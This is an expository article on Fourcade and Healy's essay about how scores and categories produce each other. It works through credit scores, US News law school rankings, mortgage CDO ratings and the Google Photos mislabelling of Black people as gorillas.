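# Fourcade and Healy's "Categories All the Way Down" (2017): how scores and categories produce each other

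## The essay and its argument

*Categories All the Way Down* (2017) is an essay by the sociologists Marion Fourcade of the University of California, Berkeley, and Kieran Healy of Duke University. It is about how the scores that lenders, insurers, magazines and websites give to people and organisations relate to the older practice of sorting people into groups. Fourcade and Healy argue that scores and categories produce each other. People build scores out of categories, then divide the scores into new categories, which go into further scores. They also worry that machine learning makes this layering larger in scale and much harder to inspect.

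The essay is eleven pages long, references included, and its form owes a lot to where it appeared. In June 2015 Humboldt University of Berlin hosted a conference named after an article Fourcade and Healy had published two years before. Both spoke there, as Jürgenmeyer and Krenn report in *Classification Situations* (2016). The sociologist Karoline Krenn then edited a special issue of Historical Social Research, *Markets and Classifications* (2017), from the talks and some further papers. In the introduction, Krenn (2017) treats markets as arrangements of exchange and competition structured by procedures for classifying and valuing things. The essay is the last of the issue's articles on this theme, and the contents page labels it a "Concluding Statement". Fourcade and Healy therefore had to comment on papers about German wine, British ethical fashion, subprime credit and sustainable investment.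 They noted that in all of these, people who use scoring tools seem both to control them and to be disciplined by them, and can't do without tools they don't fully understand. They open by asking how opaque the tools are. The essay has no new data and moves quickly through cases mostly from other people's research.

### Kinds, ranks and amounts

A nominal description gives a thing's kind, an ordinal description its rank, and a cardinal description a measured amount. In a marathon, a runner's club is nominal, the finishing place is ordinal, and the finishing time is cardinal. The place carries less information than the time, since the runner-up may have lost by one second or ten minutes.

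Fourcade and Healy call scores and classifications "dual to one another", meaning that each produces the other. People cut a continuous measure into ranked bands, then come to treat the bands as kinds of person or organisation, often with a judgement of worth attached. The Boston Marathon admits most of its field by qualifying time, so a few seconds can separate "qualifiers" from everyone else, and runners are proud of the label. Existing categories also become the starting point for new measurement. Boston sets different standards for men and women and for each age group, and when too many people qualify, the organisers rank them by how far each one beat the standard for their own group. That margin is a new score that could not exist without the groups, and the organisers set a cutoff on it to decide who gets in. Fourcade and Healy argue that many rounds of this process leave nested systems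 whose origins are hard to untangle.

It's hard to dispute that scores start from categories, but the idea that they turn into categories is more contentious, because a band on a scale need not become a kind of person. Nobody thinks of runners who finish a race in 4:10 to 4:20 as a distinct type. Jürgenmeyer and Krenn had raised a similar doubt in their note on the Berlin conference. The philosopher Ian Hacking had argued that official statistics "made up people" by supplying classes in which people came to recognise themselves. But unlike a census, which groups people together, a score picks out one person at a time, and Jürgenmeyer and Krenn questioned whether any shared "classification consciousness" could grow out of scores.

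### How a classification reaches a life

The essay's argument does not depend on shared consciousness, because its main concept, the "classification situation", concerns what happens to people and not whom they identify with. A classification situation is a person's position in a system of categories that affects what firms offer that person and at what price. It can harm or help people who have never heard of the others in their category. The concept comes from Fourcade and Healy's 2013 article, which Krenn's special issue reprinted, and it adapts an idea of Max Weber's. For Weber, the members of a class share some cause of their life chances, meaning the opportunities open to them because of their social position. That cause is ultimately their position in a market, which depends on what they own and can sell. *Classification Situations* (Fourcade and Healy 2017) adds that a formal sorting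 procedure, which Weber left out of his account of markets, may decide which position a person gets. In Weber's day almost nobody but the state had the files needed for such sorting. Now private firms do it for profit and often keep the method secret.

Some of these classifications decide who gets into a market, as redlining did by denying services to whole neighbourhoods, usually because of race. Others place the people who get in on a graded scale that sets their terms. According to the 2013 article, American lenders moved from refusing people towards accepting them at very different prices. The share of the poorest fifth of households with a transaction account rose from 56% to 75% between 1989 and 2007. Payday lenders, who advance money against the next wage, typically at annualised rates above 400%, went from about 2,000 shops in 1996 to 23,600 in 2007. Because payday borrowers need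 a bank account, wider access to banking helped these lenders grow.

Fourcade and Healy also discuss how being classified feels. Being well classified is often pleasant. Customers feel that Amazon or Netflix "gets" them, and are annoyed by a silly recommendation. Fourcade and Healy are more interested in matches that suit the seller and harm the buyer. A subprime lender may value a borrower because the borrower has a bad credit score. The borrower would prefer a different category but isn't offered one. The firm presents its costly loan as "right for them", and borrowers often come to feel that it is. Fourcade and Healy find the same pattern in for-profit colleges and poor-quality health plans. They grant that deceptive selling is as old as markets, but argue that the systems that match products and prices to people are new.

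The essay includes no interviews with borrowers, but the 2013 article draws on focus groups that the Center for Responsible Lending, an American advocacy group, held in 2010 with users of payday loans and similar services. African-American participants tended to describe the lenders as there for them when no one else was. White participants, who had generally had better access to ordinary credit, talked about "loans from hell". Fourcade and Healy trace the difference to a long history of banks turning Black customers away. The focus groups are decent evidence that people can come to accept bad terms as normal for someone like them, but weaker evidence that scoring leads them to do so. One borrower said payday lending was fair because the lenders were taking a risk and "not doing credit checks".

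### Sorting before measuring

The claim that numbers rest on categories has a long history in French sociology. Émile Durkheim held that social life would be impossible if people did not share conceptions of time, space, causality and classification. Pierre Bourdieu focused on the struggles over which categories prevail. Diaz-Bone and Didier (2016), in *The Sociology of Quantification*, follow this line of thought through to Alain Desrosières, a statistician and sociologist at INSEE, the French national statistical institute. In the 1970s Desrosières got the job of overhauling France's official occupational categories, which dated from the 1940s, and this led him to study their history. He concluded that "to quantify is to invent a convention and then to measure."

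The economics of convention, a school that studies the shared rules by which people judge and compare things, also began partly at INSEE. Diaz-Bone (2017), in *Classifications, Quantifications and Quality Conventions in Markets*, describes one of its early experiments. Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot asked people to sort others into occupational categories, and gave them incomplete information so that they would have to argue. Two participants, Martine and Renée, disagreed about whether a chambermaid belongs with a female factory worker. Martine thought the two workers led quite different lives, while Renée pointed out that neither job needs any qualifications. More facts about chambermaids would not have settled the argument, because the two women disagreed about what makes jobs alike. Somebody has to decide that before anyone can count the workers in a category, and the count depends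 on the decision.

Categories can also be more recent than they seem. Robert Salais and colleagues, in work that Diaz-Bone summarises, found that "unemployment" took shape together with industrial employment on open-ended contracts. An unemployment rate is a cardinal measure built on a category with that history. Users of such figures rarely see the history, and Desrosières and Thévenot explained this with what they called the statistical chain. Statisticians draw up categories, survey staff apply them, coders interpret the answers, and the public finally takes the result for a plain picture of reality.

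Fourcade and Healy extend this reasoning from official statistics to market scores. They write that any measurement passes through a classifier, and that a market score also takes in material other people have already classified, so scores are "categories all the way down". The phrase plays on the old joke that the world rests on a turtle, which stands on another turtle, and so on forever. The layers of any particular score do stop somewhere, and the essay at one point treats the individual mortgage as the bottom layer of a mortgage security. But the bottom layer is also a category, because someone has decided what counts as a mortgage or a missed payment.

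If the claim is only that all measurement involves some sorting, it is true but not very informative. Even a marathon time depends on a convention, since the clock can start with the gun or when the runner crosses the starting line. The choice makes almost no difference to the leaders' times, but it can change those at the back of a big field by many minutes. The claim matters more for composite scores, which are single numbers calculated from several separately defined and weighted measures. Fourcade and Healy say that a small change in the definitions or the weights may alter the results dramatically. Suppose one school gets 80 for its students and 60 for its staff, while a second gets 65 and 75. With equal weights they tie at 70. With no change in either school, the first leads by 72 to 69 if the student score gets 60% of the weight, and the second leads by 71 to 68 if the staff score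 does.

### What follows from the layers

A score can therefore change because of decisions made elsewhere, since the makers of most scores rely on outside organisations to define and record the data they use. If a bank cuts its customers' credit limits, for instance, their credit scores get worse although the customers have done nothing.

Fourcade and Healy then argue that these ingredients can be recombined endlessly. As soon as someone designs a new type of score, competitors appear, and a magazine that wants a share of the college rankings business needs its own way of analyzing the data. They think the most powerful scores hold a market together but can still be adapted to each client's purposes. Firms can use the same data to estimate the highest price a person would pay, or how easily that person can be fooled. Fourcade and Healy apply to digital scoring the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's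 distinction between cameras and engines, which he borrowed from Milton Friedman. Firms use scoring to extract profit from customers as well as to get a picture of them.

The number of possible scores is endless as a matter of arithmetic, but whether markets actually fill up with rivals is an empirical question. The reprinted article offers some evidence that they don't. In it, Fourcade and Healy describe many market classification systems as close to monopolies, and mention that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, produces many variants of its own score. Recombination may often result in one firm selling many scores.

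The remaining consequence is that those being ranked will pay to learn what determines their rank. Consultants sell this knowledge to universities, much as search-engine optimisers sell website owners a better place in Google's results. Sometimes the rankers sell it themselves. In 2017, Times Higher Education, which publishes a ranking of the world's universities, was marketing "strategic solutions" to universities. Fourcade and Healy suggest that the chance to sell such services may be the main reason for inventing a ranking, but they give only one example, so this is best taken as a suspicion.

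### Categories that pass for natural

The essay ends by returning to Durkheim, who used the term "social fact" for something made by society that individuals meet as an external constraint. Arbitrary legal categories and amateurish rankings can already become social facts. Fourcade and Healy expect the new classifiers to create them more effectively, because they combine technical authority and very large scale with methods that even experts often cannot follow. People would lose sight of the classifying and its criteria, and would be left with "a set of natural categories" that it is in their interest to believe in and live up to.

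This is a carefully worded forecast. Fourcade and Healy say the new methods have "the potential" to do this, and they admit to exaggerating a little when they compare them to the Delphic oracle. Their own example of law school rankings, which they present as a social fact of just this kind, shows that categories can harden without opacity, since anyone can look up what goes into the rankings. Opacity would take away the remedy, because researchers have often exposed the arbitrary parts of older systems by studying how they worked, and nobody can do that with a classifier they are unable to take apart.

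"Categories All the Way Down" only partly supports the summary that categories multiply, grow finer, and now come from machines instead of officials. Its passage on recombination describes scores multiplying, and new categories follow only if people then divide those scores into groups. Fourcade and Healy do write that computers can learn to classify data on their own. The contrast with officials is less accurate, because the older classifiers in the essay include a news magazine and credit-scoring companies as well as states, and in 2017 Fourcade and Healy thought deep learning, the layered form of machine learning that worried them most, was only beginning to spread across markets.

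The idea that categories become finer has the least support in the essay. The essay mentions that firms "relentlessly segment" their data, but its argument doesn't depend on categories getting smaller. Dividing a score into bands even loses detail, since a runner who beat the standard by a second and one who beat it by twenty minutes are both qualifiers. The theme appears mostly in Fourcade and Healy's other work. In their 2013 article, they describe companies gathering "increasingly fine-grained knowledge" of possible customers, and end with the thought that those who now pay more are no longer simply the poor but "much more specific categories of people". HIIG's *social order in the digital society*, a summary of one of Fourcade's lectures, also describes lenders drawing ever finer distinctions between borrowers as computers arrived in the 1970s and 1980s.

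## Credit scores and law school rankings

The credit score and the US News & World Report ranking of American law schools are the easiest of the essay's composite scores to analyze, because their makers publish the main components.

### A credit limit and a credit score

In Fourcade and Healy's example, a cut in credit limits lowers a person's score by raising credit utilisation, the share of available credit that the person is using. Suppose a borrower owes $2,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, a utilisation of 20%. If the bank cuts the limit to $4,000, utilisation rises to 50% and the score falls. FICO's published guide gives "amounts owed" about 30% of its standard score, but utilisation is only one of several measures under that heading, so we can't tell from this figure how many points the borrower would lose. The bank may have cut the limit because of its own money troubles, but other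 lenders will take the lower score as information about the borrower.

Utilisation also depends on what the bank chooses to report. American lenders send data to the credit bureaus voluntarily, as the sociologist Akos Rona-Tas explains in *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings* (2017), another article in Krenn's special issue. Rona-Tas cites a 2004 study in which Federal Reserve Board researchers examined the credit records of 301,000 people. The credit limit was missing from 19% of revolving accounts, and 46% of the people had at least one account with a missing limit. Without the limit, nobody can calculate utilisation. Some large lenders didn't report small late payments, so the same lapse could count against one borrower and not another. When one collection agency passed a debt to another, a single unpaid bill could appear in the file twice.

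These differences in what counts as a credit event arise before any calculation. Other differences are plain mistakes. According to Rona-Tas, the Federal Trade Commission found in 2012 that 21% of consumers had spotted errors that led to a change in their record, and for 13% the change affected their score. Rona-Tas's own report from the credit bureau Experian listed nine variants of the name and was filed under a wrong one. Historically, according to Kiviat (2019), scoring could work at scale only after lenders and bureaus had standardised and computerised personal records, which took generations.

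### One file, many scores

Rona-Tas borrows the term "off-label use" from medicine, where doctors prescribe drugs for purposes that regulators haven't approved. For credit ratings, it means any use other than helping a lender judge whether a borrower will repay a loan. The article covers car insurance, renting and hiring in the United States, with figures from 2016 or earlier.

By then, more than 90% of American car insurers were using credit history in some way, mostly through custom versions of the score. An insurer matches people's credit histories with their past insurance claims, then chooses the weights that best predict claims instead of missed payments. FICO supplied the three big credit bureaus with the technology for both credit and insurance scores. TransUnion, one of the three, similarly reweighted its credit model to produce a score for landlords. Fourcade and Healy also mention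 versions that predict whether an applicant will be tempted by a particular loan and then repay it. These scores are a literal example of what they call "recombination", since the records stay the same and only the predicted outcome and the weights change.

The insurance industry says credit history predicts claims because people who pay their debts are also careful drivers. Rona-Tas thinks it more likely that the score picks up poverty. Drivers with savings often pay for a small dent themselves to keep their premium down, while poorer drivers have to claim. Rona-Tas doesn't test this explanation, but finds a weakness in the industry's evidence. Many of the studies group people with similar scores and compare the groups' average claims. Averaging removes most of the variation between individuals, so the relationship looks much stronger than it is for any one driver.

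Insurers then divide the score into tiers, usually "preferred", "standard" and "non-standard". In many states, regulators look closely at the prices within a tier but not at the rules for assigning people to tiers. An insurer that wants to charge some customers more can therefore raise the minimum score for the better tier. Those customers move into a more expensive category even though their driving and credit records haven't changed. This example comes closer than any other in Rona-Tas's article to the duality of scores and classifications, and it also shows that a firm may have commercial reasons for where it draws the line.

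Employers usually look at the credit report itself. In a 2009 survey of 433 firms, 60% ran credit checks on at least some job candidates and 13% did so for every opening. Yet Rona-Tas found little or no evidence that credit history predicts job performance. The checks came at a bad time for people who had lost their jobs in the financial crisis. The share of the population with a FICO score below 600 rose from 15% before 2008 to 25% afterwards.

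Rona-Tas argues that off-label use does harm in two ways. The first is that errors spread. In simplified form, a credit score is

R = b(X + m) + e

where X is the person's true record, m is the mistake in the file, b is the set of weights and e is the error in the prediction. An insurer can replace b with weights of its own, but it still gets m. A large lender can live with random mistakes because they roughly cancel out across its customers. For the person with the bad file, the same mistake turns up again at the insurer and the landlord.

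The other harm is a feedback loop. A low score makes credit more expensive, and off-label use adds more expensive insurance and perhaps a lost job, all of which leave less money for repaying debts. The score then helps to cause the default it predicted, and so becomes more accurate. There is good evidence that this happens through credit. The economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman randomly assigned loan terms to borrowers and found that higher interest and faster repayment schedules made default more likely. For insurance, housing and jobs, Rona-Tas offers mostly a plausible argument rather than evidence, and concedes that the loop is "far from ironclad", because a landlord can overlook a poor score and relatives can help with the bills. Rona-Tas worries more about companies combining the records directly. Equifax, the third big bureau, bought the payroll firm TALX for $1.4 billion in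 2007 and later sold lenders a product that combined credit history with income and wealth. If an error in someone's credit history led to a lost job, it could then count twice, once in the credit history and again in the income data.

### How schools worked on their rank

Borrowers can do little about the definitions behind their scores, but law schools have staff, money and a strong interest in finding out how their ranking works. For its account of law schools, the essay relies on *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. They combined observation with more than 200 in-depth interviews with law students, deans and other administrators, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *New RSF Book Engines of Anxiety in the News*. This is strong evidence of how people inside the schools think about the ranking. It is less suited to measuring how much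 of any change the ranking caused, because nearly every accredited school was ranked, which left no obvious comparison group.

Tipping the Scales' *Yale Crowned Top Law School In 2017 U.S. News Ranking* (2016) lists the weights U.S. News used a year before the essay, and Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026) lists the current ones.

| Component | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of legal academics | 25% | 12.5% |
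| Survey of lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
| Admission test scores | 12.5% | 5% |
| Undergraduate grades | 10% | 4% |
| Acceptance rate | 2.5% | 1% |
| Employment and bar exam results | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty, library and other resources | 15% | 7% |

Schools looked for the components of their rank that they could most easily change. They set target medians for test scores and grades, and looked for applicants who would help reach them. In 2022, Espeland and Sauder told the politics site Good Authority that schools were under pressure to give scholarships for merit instead of need, because they were trying to "buy" students with high scores. Some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, whose students at one time didn't count towards the median. Others gave short-term jobs to their own unemployed graduates, who then counted as employed. Both practices improved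 a school's figures by moving people from one category to another.

Schools could improve their results on the remaining components in similar ways. A school could lower its acceptance rate by attracting more applicants to reject, and it could spend more. In a version of the formula from about 2008, reproduced by the State Bar of California, spending per student carried 11.25% of the total weight and the student-faculty ratio only 3%. Spending included financial aid, so scholarships could help a school in two parts of the formula. Schools also sent promotional material to the people who voted in the surveys.

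Fourcade and Healy point out that with a given pool of applicants, a school may be unable to raise both its diversity and its test scores. The ranking formula included test scores but not diversity.

### Why a weak measure binds

Fourcade and Healy call the ranking "opaque and transparent at the same time". Anyone can see which factors go into it, but nobody can give a convincing reason for their weights. This is a looser use of "opaque" than calling a formula secret or too complicated to follow. An administrator could know every weight exactly and still not know why library resources should count for 0.75%.

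Fourcade and Healy describe the ranking's success as a puzzle, since relatively few people read the magazine that produced it and few experts would defend its methods. They suggest that an arbitrary order may be better than none. A simpler explanation is that people have reason to follow a ranking if they expect others to. David Lat, a lawyer turned writer, says he chose Yale some thirty years ago because it was the highest-ranked school that offered him a place. In Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026), Lat adds that judges choosing clerks and law firm partners choosing associates also consider rank. Even an applicant who thinks the formula is silly would take a risk by ignoring the ranking. So would a dean, because a fall in rank can upset alumni, reduce the number of applicants and possibly lead to the dean's replacement.

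### Can the best schools leave?

The essay makes one exception, arguing that very high-status schools, unlike most others, can sometimes ignore a criterion and rely on their older, unmeasured prestige. Its example is Harvard Law School's decision in March 2017 to accept the GRE, a general test for graduate study, as well as the LSAT, the usual law school admission test. Fourcade and Healy admit that this was a modest rebellion, since Harvard had only added another standardised test. US News now counts GRE scores alongside LSAT scores.

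A much better test began on 16 November 2022, when Yale, which had ranked first in every edition, said it would stop taking part in the US News rankings. In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report Rankings* (2022), its dean, Heather Gerken, called the rankings "profoundly flawed". One of her complaints was about how US News categorized graduates. She said it discounted Yale-funded fellowships in public-interest work so heavily that it in effect classed the graduates who held them as unemployed, and that it did the same to graduates who went on to further degrees. Harvard withdrew within hours, and Berkeley, Georgetown, Columbia and Stanford soon followed (IAALS, *Law Schools Pull Out of U.S. News Rankings*). More than 60 of the nearly 200 accredited schools eventually withdrew.

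After talks with over 100 law schools, US News promised to give less weight to reputation surveys and more to outcomes, according to Yale Daily News' *U.S. News rankings to be modified, Yale Law doubles down on withdrawal*. It also rebuilt the formula around public data, much of it collected by the American Bar Association, so that it no longer needed the schools' help. Yale still refused to take part, but US News kept ranking it and the other schools that withdrew. It discarded the ratings these schools submitted in its academic survey, TaxProf Blog reported.

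Some schools that had already announced their withdrawal still sent promotional material to Derek Muller, a law professor who votes in the reputation survey. Muller called it a "partial boycott" in Above the Law's *Law School Rankings 'Boycott' Seems Like… Not So Much A Boycott* (2022).

The essay's claim is partly right. Espeland and Sauder said that schools which refused to cooperate in the ranking's early years dropped sharply, and that leaving would be much riskier for schools outside the elite. Sarah Zearfoss, a dean at Michigan's law school, said in Bloomberg Government's *Law School Boycott of U.S. News Ranking Is a Big Nothing Burger* that the boycott "had to start with Yale". But dozens of less prestigious schools followed. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) shows that thirteen elite schools that withdrew all stayed in the top 15 for the next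 three editions. This is poor evidence that prestige protected them, because by then US News could rank a school perfectly well without its cooperation. High status seems to have mattered for going first, but it didn't get any school out of the ranking.

### The ranking in 2026

Participation has largely recovered. FindLaw reports that 157 schools answered the US News survey for the April 2026 edition, leaving about 40 that did not. In that edition Yale lost first place for the first time, falling to a tie for second with Chicago, while Stanford ranked first alone. The main difference was in employment. Among 2024 graduates, 98.4% of Stanford's 199 were in full-time, long-term jobs or further study, compared with 96.2% of Yale's 215. Yale would have matched Stanford's rate with about five more graduates in work. US News now counts further study as employment, as Gerken had wanted, which brings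 its definition closer to Yale's.

The change of weights also tests the essay's claim that feedback in the measures "seems to ensure the reproduction of the existing status order". That was a reasonable reading when reputation surveys made up 40% of the score, but they now make up 25%, and schools' overall ranks have diverged from their reputations. TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026) lists Harvard as tied for second among academics but sixth overall, Berkeley as tied for fifth but sixteenth overall, and Georgetown as tied for eleventh but eighteenth overall. If the ranking creates status as well as recording it, academics should begin to rate Berkeley and Georgetown lower over the next few years. If they don't, the older prestige depends less on the ranking than the essay suggests.

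Berkeley's dean, Erwin Chemerinsky, hoped in 2022 that the withdrawals would force US News to change its metrics. They did. In 2026 he blamed the school's fall on changes in the formula, according to The Law Reporters' *Stanford Overtakes Yale to Claim Top Spot*. US News told The Stanford Daily that it had changed no weights that year. Both could be right about different periods, because the large revision came in 2023 and Berkeley has slipped in each edition since.

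The ranking has also produced a category. Lawyers call the leading schools the "T14", after the fourteen that traditionally held the top places and sent more of their graduates to federal clerkships and well-paid firms. In 2026, a three-way tie for thirteenth place put fifteen schools into the T14, while Berkeley and Georgetown dropped out. A recruiter who uses the label as a filter would treat the schools in thirteenth and sixteenth place as different kinds of school. There is no good evidence yet on whether recruiters will still treat Berkeley and Georgetown as members.

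The ranking's current influence is also uncertain. Muller says that it still matters to applicants but that more of them now look at cost and job prospects. Kaplan, a test-preparation company, said in 2025 that it could still affect recruitment, donations and administrators' job security. The boycott does show that organised and prestigious institutions can get a category changed, even when they can't escape the score built on it. Borrowers have no comparable way to bargain. They can ask a credit bureau to correct a mistake, but a bank's decision to lower a credit limit isn't a mistake the bureau can correct.

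## Mortgage securities and image recognition

Law schools could look up what went into their rank. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some buyers of mortgage securities could likewise look up the individual loans behind them, but most relied on a letter grade. Fourcade and Healy use this case to show how people come to trust a category after losing sight of its contents. They rely on Donald MacKenzie's *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), which used trade documents and 87 interviews to trace how the market judged these securities. MacKenzie held 29 of the interviews before the crisis, so those answers could not have been attempts to excuse it.

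### Bonds made of bonds

A bank sold a pool of mortgages to a separate legal entity, which paid for it by selling bonds to investors. The bonds came in slices, or tranches. When borrowers defaulted, the lowest slice took the first losses, and each higher slice lost money only after those below it were wiped out. Rating agencies graded the slices from AAA downwards. In a typical deal built on subprime loans, about four-fifths of the total was rated AAA, the same grade as US government debt.

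The BBB slices near the bottom were harder to sell, so banks pooled BBB slices from many deals and sliced the pool again. The product was a type of collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and most of it was also rated AAA. Banks made money because investors accepted less interest on the new AAA slices than the underlying BBB bonds paid.

Mortgage securities clearly show how scores and categories produce each other. One team at a rating agency estimated the risk of a mortgage bond and turned the estimate into a letter grade. Another team turned the letter back into a default probability and used it to grade the CDO that contained the bond. The second team could tell from the letter roughly how likely each bond was to default, but not which bonds would default at the same time.

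In a toy example, a pool holds 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, and one slice of the pool loses money only if more than 15 bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the slice has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of a loss. If the bonds all default together or not at all, the chance is 5%, the same as for a single bond.

The bonds don't all have to default together for this to happen. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance of a slump, and each bond has a 24% chance of default in a slump and 4% otherwise. Each bond's overall chance of default is still 5%, but the slice now loses money about 4.9% of the time. Nobody could distinguish these cases by looking only at the bonds' individual ratings.

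### Where the 0.3 came from

The agencies' models included a correlation, a number for how closely defaults were linked, which runs from 0 for no link to 1 for bonds that move together. Standard & Poor's used 0.3 for bonds backed by the same type of loan. It already used that figure for companies in the same industry, partly because it gave results in line with an older method. Mortgage bonds had defaulted too rarely for anyone to estimate their correlation reliably. One interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs built from BBB slices unprofitable.

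In about 2006, some specialists at one agency worked upwards from the mortgages out of curiosity and got a correlation of around 0.8. The correlation was high because a large pool of mortgages from all over the country already evens out the bad luck of individual borrowers. The remaining risk, such as a nationwide fall in house prices, is shared by every pool, so pooling the bonds does little to reduce it. The agencies were in effect counting the same diversification twice. The specialists weren't responsible for rating mortgage CDOs and thought their method simplistic, so they never wrote it up.

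The table compares the three-year default rates assumed in Standard & Poor's software in June 2006 with the actual default rates, as of July 2009, of subprime mortgage bonds issued in 2005–2007.

| Rating | Assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

Correlation explains why losses on the bonds spread so easily into the AAA slices of the CDOs. It doesn't explain these errors in the bonds' own default rates, which also reflect falling house prices, unemployment and careless lending. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund put losses on mortgage CDOs and similar products at $290 billion, the largest category in its estimate.

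Fourcade and Healy write that people lost sight of "even a modest correlation" among the bonds. MacKenzie found that the agencies did assume a modest correlation, but that the evidence from the mortgages themselves pointed to a much higher one.

MacKenzie blames much of the failure on the division of labour, and supports this with a comparison. Some CDOs consisted of slices of other CDOs that held company debt. A single team rated both layers of these CDOs, so it merged the underlying debts and analysed them directly. This made the repackaging less profitable, and the market stayed far smaller.

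Traditional buyers of BBB mortgage slices had often asked for the records of individual mortgages, spent up to a week checking them, and could demand changes to the pool. By 2005–2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB slices, and the time for checking was often less than a day. CDO managers also complained about quality, but they had to buy something to earn their fees.

### Belief and interest

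Fourcade and Healy say that people in the market overlooked the risks partly because they believed in their tools and partly because they profited from that belief, and MacKenzie has evidence of both.

The best evidence that traders believed in the AAA label is a trade by a group at Morgan Stanley. The group expected BBB mortgage bonds to default, so it bought $2 billion of protection against this. To cover the premiums, it sold protection on at least $16 billion of AAA slices of CDOs, which were largely made of the same kind of BBB bonds. If enough of those bonds defaulted, the AAA slices would fail too, so it is hard to see why anyone would make that trade without trusting the label. The group lost about $9 billion.

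Other investors didn't need to trust it. An employee of one agency told some investors that a product a rival had rated AAA deserved only BBB. They agreed, but still welcomed the AAA because it let them hold less capital in reserve. MacKenzie found no clear sign that the agencies saw the danger in mortgage CDOs and ignored it for the fees. But emails released by a US Senate subcommittee in 2010 suggest that people at the agencies worried about market share and doubted some ratings.

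### Kinds of opacity

Fourcade and Healy take their account of opacity from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016). Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of the technical skill needed to follow a method, and machine learning itself and the scale at which it works.

The mortgage CDOs don't fit neatly under any of these. The loan records existed, the agencies published descriptions of their models, and many of the modellers had doctorates in mathematics or physics. A full calculation from the loans upwards would have taken a great deal of computing power, but the specialists' rough version was enough to give a warning. The agencies lacked a team whose job covered both layers.

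According to Fourcade and Healy, opacity from machine learning has now "superseded" the other two kinds. "Joined" would be more accurate, since a company can also keep a machine-learned model secret.

To see where this opacity comes from, it helps to follow how a layered neural network learns to label photos. A photo enters the network as a long list of numbers for the brightness and colour of its pixels. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on the total if it is above zero. In symbols, a common version is

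output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on. The last layer produces a probability for each possible label.

The network's weights start out random, so its first guesses are useless. It is trained on photos that people have already labelled. After each guess, the program calculates a penalty, often the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1. The program then works back through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. It repeats this over a huge number of photos.

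Developers choose the photos, the labels and the training procedure, but they don't write the rule for telling gorillas from people. Training produces that rule, which is spread over a vast number of weights that mean little individually. Training penalises mistakes only on the photos it uses, so if few of them show dark-skinned people, a network can do badly on such people with almost no effect on its overall result.

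### The missing gorillas

In May 2015 Google released its Photos app, which labelled users' pictures automatically. A couple of months later the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photos of Black people as gorillas. Google's chief social architect, Yonatan Zunger, apologised on Twitter and said the team had removed the "gorilla" tag from its database, according to PhoneArena's *Google Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes*.

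Google later told Wired that it had also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Wired found that the search term "African american" brought up only a picture of a grazing antelope, while "black man" and "black woman" brought up black-and-white photos.

The block was still in place in 2023, when The New York Times tested the app on 44 images, as PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) describes. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the photos showed primates. Apple's app couldn't find gorillas either. Microsoft's OneDrive failed to identify any animals, according to the AI Incident Database's *Apparent Failure to Accurately Label Primates in Image Recognition Software*.

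Fourcade and Healy call removing the label the "only workable solution", because nobody could take the classifier apart to fix this one error. They give no source for this, and Google may have removed the label because it couldn't rule the error out, even if engineers could make it rarer. Retraining the network on more photos of dark-skinned people, or showing the label only when the network gave it a very high probability, might have made the error rarer, but neither could guarantee that it would never happen again. With one such error per million photos of people, a billion photos would still produce a thousand. Google loses little if users can't search for gorillas and a great deal if the insult is repeated. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) also attributes the block, which remained despite big advances in image recognition,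 to fear of repeating the mistake.

Google has since rebuilt the app's search around Gemini, its family of AI models. After complaints, it promised a toggle for returning to the older search, as Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports. The 2023 test came before this change, so it doesn't show how the new search handles gorillas. Similar mistakes have continued elsewhere. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), a writer describes how Apple's app confused their late grandmother, a Black woman born in Ghana, with a family dog. One family's experience doesn't show how common such errors are.

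### Officials' categories and learned ones

Fourcade and Healy end their discussion of Google Photos by asking what the categories were "in the end". When a network is trained on labelled photos, people supply the categories and the network learns the boundaries between them. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, distinguish this from unsupervised learning, in which software groups similar items without labels. Unsupervised learning comes closer to a machine making its own categories, though the sociologist Rogers Brubaker disputes that a machine "classifier" classifies in the sociological sense.

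Henry Farrell and Fourcade compare machine learning with the state bureaucracies studied by the political scientist James Scott. Officials simplified societies to govern them, for example by imposing surnames so they could collect taxes. Their categories were few and broad, whereas categories learned by machines can be much narrower and can change as new data arrive. Netflix, for instance, places each viewer in one of more than 2,000 "microcommunities", and an unusual viewer might in principle cause a new one to appear. Farrell and Fourcade thus argue much more directly than the 2017 essay does that categories are becoming finer.

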